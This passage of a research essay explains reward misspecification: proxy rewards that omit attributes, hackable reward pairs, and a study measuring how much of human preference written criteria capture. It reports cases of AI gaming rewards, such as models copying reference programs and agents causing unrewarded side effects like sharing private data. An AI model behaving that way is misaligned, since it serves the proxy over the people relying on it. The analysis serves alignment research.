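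They proved that optimising such a proxy eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if people care less and less about each further unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

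Suppose people want an answer to have both detail x and clarity y, which compete for a reader's attention:

U = 10 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y), with x + y ≤ 4

The reward counts only detail. The policy starts with clear answers that lack detail and trades one for the other.

| Detail | Clarity | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 8 | −4 | −6.00 |
| 10 | −6 | −54.00 |

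Training helps at first because the answers lacked detail. Later, extra detail adds almost no value, while each lost unit of clarity doubles the damage. Answer quality therefore rises and then falls, the familiar pattern of overoptimisation, even though the reward measures detail accurately and without noise.

The harm is unlimited only because clarity can fall without limit. If clarity could not fall below 0, training would end at (4, 0), which is exactly as good as the start. There is a limit to how bad a single answer can be, but an agent that manages money or machinery can do much more damage through something its reward omits.

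Choosing the attributes more carefully doesn't solve the problem. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommender system, the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but can reward only two. Total utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two the designer picks. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with economic contracts, which never cover every case either, and concludes that better engineering alone won't remove such gaps.

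One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. A KL penalty is a crude substitute, since it discourages all change, including improvement.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At (0, 4), a little more detail is worth 16 times as much as a little more clarity, so the developer rewards detail. At (2, 2) the two are worth the same, so the developer stops. Such updates provably keep improving the outcome if the policy changes slowly and wastes nothing. A wasteful policy might give up a great deal of clarity for a tiny gain in detail, and the only safe response to the worst such policy is to switch it off immediately.

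### Why a simpler reward is not automatically safe

A restricted reward would still be safe if it only blurred distinctions and never reversed them. Skalse and colleagues examined when this is possible. In symbols, their test for a *hackable* pair of rewards is whether any two policies, π and π′, have expected rewards J in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

One reward is a *simplification* of another if it gives equal value to some policies that the other ranks differently, but never reverses the other's ordering or breaks its ties. One example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean.

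| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen |

Roughly, leaving out details is safe as long as all of them together matter less than any detail the proxy keeps.

These results assume that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also act at random, the reward pair in the first row of the table becomes hackable. For example, suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The first policy has the higher proxy value (1 versus 0.9) but the lower true value (1 versus 1.9).

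This happens in general because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy does each thing. If two rewards give different relative weights to anything, some small change in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. The exceptions are rewards that rank all policies identically and rewards that never vary. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, an online summary by one of the researchers, adds that this holds even among policies close to a given starting policy. A KL limit therefore doesn't make a simplified reward safe, although it can reduce the damage.

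Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite list of policies, every reward forms an unhackable pair with another reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the proof by adding a condition that excludes lists whose policies differ along only one dimension. According to the online summary, the result is unlikely to help in practice because the second reward comes from changing the first so slightly that no two policies on the list swap order. Language models also choose words at random, so their possible policies don't form a finite list.

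Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. This is a strong objection to any claim that simplicity makes a reward safe. But it doesn't support using a more expressive reward model, because their theorem applies to every imperfect reward, including one with billions of weights.

The definition is also very strict, because a pair counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that training would almost never find. Guarantees are possible under the weaker threshold that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that optimising its repaired rewards can't leave the policy worse than it was at the start.

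### How much written criteria miss

How much of what people value is missing from any list is an empirical question. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgments from seven domains: mathematics, code, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. These were judgments people had already made, such as accepting a paper, awarding a prize or upvoting a story. They built 42 prediction tasks from this data, 28 of which had all the models needed for the main comparison.

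For each task they compared three predictors of the same judgments.

1. The first uses only programs, which might check whether a code change breaks any tests.
2. The second adds written criteria marked by a language model, such as whether the author explains what changed and why.
3. The full model is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on the texts and judgments, with or without the criterion scores, whichever works better.

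The *verifiability gap* is how much better the second predictor does than the first, and the *articulability gap* is how much better the full model does than the second. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the articulability gap reflects tacit knowledge, the standards that people share but struggle to put into words.

Accuracy here is the probability that a predictor scores a preferred text above one that wasn't preferred, so guessing gives 0.5. For story upvotes, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria captured 0.165 of the full model's 0.292 advantage over guessing, or 57%. The last column of the table below gives this share for six tasks.

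| Judgment | Programs | With criteria | Full model | Share articulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |
| Agency response to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Citations of a research paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
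| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Spangher and colleagues report that people's preferences were at least 85% articulable in code, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks within these domains varied more, as the table shows. They were surprised that most of what makes a joke popular was easy to state, though hard to check with a program.

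Experts' selections were the easiest to articulate and community votes the hardest, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision. When two annotators read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a novel idea, but often had trouble describing these qualities further.

These estimates probably overstate how much a rubric for training a policy would capture. The second predictor could use a large pool of criteria, and a trained model learned from the judgments how to combine the marks. For story upvotes, accuracy rose from 0.607 with eight criteria to 0.665 with 144. A rubric for training a policy is usually much shorter and has fixed weights.

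### Ruling out other explanations

The gap would also appear if the researchers had simply missed some good criteria. They ran four automatic methods for finding criteria and also drew on 53,413 that people had written, then estimated what was still missing with a technique that ecologists use to count unseen species. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to new species, many species probably remain. Here the species are criteria, and the estimated upper limit on the missing accuracy is

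G · μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the accuracy gained by searching for more criteria and μ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new. If the search added 0.02 and half of the last proposals were new, the missing criteria could add at most another 0.02.

The limit on gains from further search assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, which isn't always true. For predicting the BBC's most-read articles, the limit after one round was 0.007, but later rounds added 0.018. Later limits on that task held up better. For story upvotes, one missing criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the most productive round of the search to close the gap.

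However, across 13 tasks, the average unarticulated share fell from 38% to 21% once Spangher and colleagues included other methods' criteria and the allowance for undiscovered ones. The true gap may be smaller still, because no expert wrote a rubric specifically for the study.

The full model might also have learned spurious signals. To find these, the researchers scrambled the words of each text and checked whether a feature still predicted the judgment, which would mean it didn't depend on what the text said. They also checked whether each feature still predicted the judgment among texts of similar length, date or topic, and used a language model to assess whether it reflected quality or only the circumstances of the text. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and it identified the mark as spurious.

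Spangher and colleagues dealt with spurious features by comparing only texts that shared them, deleting them from the text, or subtracting their estimated effect from the scores. Subtracting 70 such features reduced the full model's accuracy on story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria's 0.665. But the full model stayed ahead in only three of 13 tasks. They consider the other ten uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality that correlates with a spurious feature. That is reasonable, but it leaves only three tasks with strong evidence that the gap isn't spurious.

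### What selecting by written criteria loses

The gap affects which texts a model selects. In 13 of 16 tasks where people had chosen among several texts, such as answers to one question, the full model's first choice matched theirs more often than the criteria's did. The difference was 17 percentage points for citations and 6 for story upvotes.

Spangher and colleagues then tested how the full model and the criteria ranked new responses. For each prompt, language models wrote 18 responses, and the researchers added some written by people. The response that the full model scored highest ranked at about the 70th percentile on the criteria, but the response that scored highest on the criteria ranked at only about the 60th percentile under the full model. For a prompt about a necromancer, the top response on the criteria was a scene full of dialogue and rising tension, while the full model's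 top response was a first-person account with a distinctive voice.

They conclude that emphasizing stated criteria loses preferences the criteria don't state, while selecting with the full model loses less of what the criteria measure. Part of this asymmetry is expected, since the full model can use the criterion scores but the criteria can't use whatever else the full model has learned. A random response would rank at about the 50th percentile, so selecting by the criteria still did somewhat better than chance by the full model's standard. The experiment shows a missed improvement, whereas the medical policy got worse overall as its rubric score rose.

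### Why the extra accuracy may not be safe to reward

Spangher and colleagues did not train a policy against either model. Their full model is an ordinary network fitted to human choices, so it may have the same exploitable errors as other reward models. A reward model can also predict people's choices better without selecting better responses, as happened when Bravansky and colleagues lengthened a reward model's list of named features.

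Some of what people can't articulate may also be bias. The search for spurious signals tests only features that someone has named, so an unnamed bias would count as part of the gap. The judgments could easily contain such a bias, since citations measure attention as well as quality. Spangher and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's verdicts on the same cultural works varied with their social exposure. They interpret the larger gaps in group decisions as a sign of shared tacit standards, but people copying one another could produce the same pattern.

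A developer may also have good reason to ignore part of what people prefer. In mathematics, automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept, with an accuracy of at most 0.55. Someone training a model to write correct proofs wouldn't want to replace those checks with a prediction of which answer people will like.

### When omission costs more than false detail

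A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off under light optimisation. Suppose a restricted reward perfectly captures a share a of the variation in gold reward and nothing else. A richer reward captures all of it but adds independent error with e times the variance of the gold reward. If everything follows bell curves, best-of-n achieves √a of the best possible gain with the restricted reward and 1/√(1 + e) with the richer one. The richer reward is therefore better if

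e < 1/a − 1

If the restricted reward captures 60% of the variance in the gold reward, the richer one can have error variance up to 67% of that variance and still do better. If the restricted reward captures 90%, the limit is 11%. These are shares of variance, so Spangher and colleagues' percentages can't be substituted directly.

What a restricted reward leaves out is likely to matter more than what a learned model overrates when the reward model only chooses among a few ordinary drafts of a story or ranks papers for a human editor. Written criteria miss a lot in these domains, and such a limited search rarely turns up the strange responses that a learned model overrates.

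Heavy optimisation makes both errors more dangerous. False detail does the most harm when a policy can easily produce the wrongly rewarded property. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses one source of such errors. People may rate a situation highly because it usually leads to something good, and a reward learned from their ratings can then assign value to the situation itself. The paper proves, in a simple example, that even slight confusion of this kind can make the optimal policy severely misaligned.

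In long training runs on mathematics or code, automatic checks cover most of the goal, so false detail in the reward is usually a greater risk than omissions. Omissions still cause problems, as when models copied the reference program, but they are usually easier to find and fix than an unidentified error in a large network.

For agents that act in the world, leaving something out of the reward can be worse, even if the task is easy to check. A program can confirm that an agent booked the cheapest flight without detecting that it also cancelled a meeting or shared private data. Like clarity in the two-attribute example, these side effects may have no natural limit to how bad they can get. A learned reward model helps only if its training data contain such side effects, so the agent also needs direct limits on what it may change.
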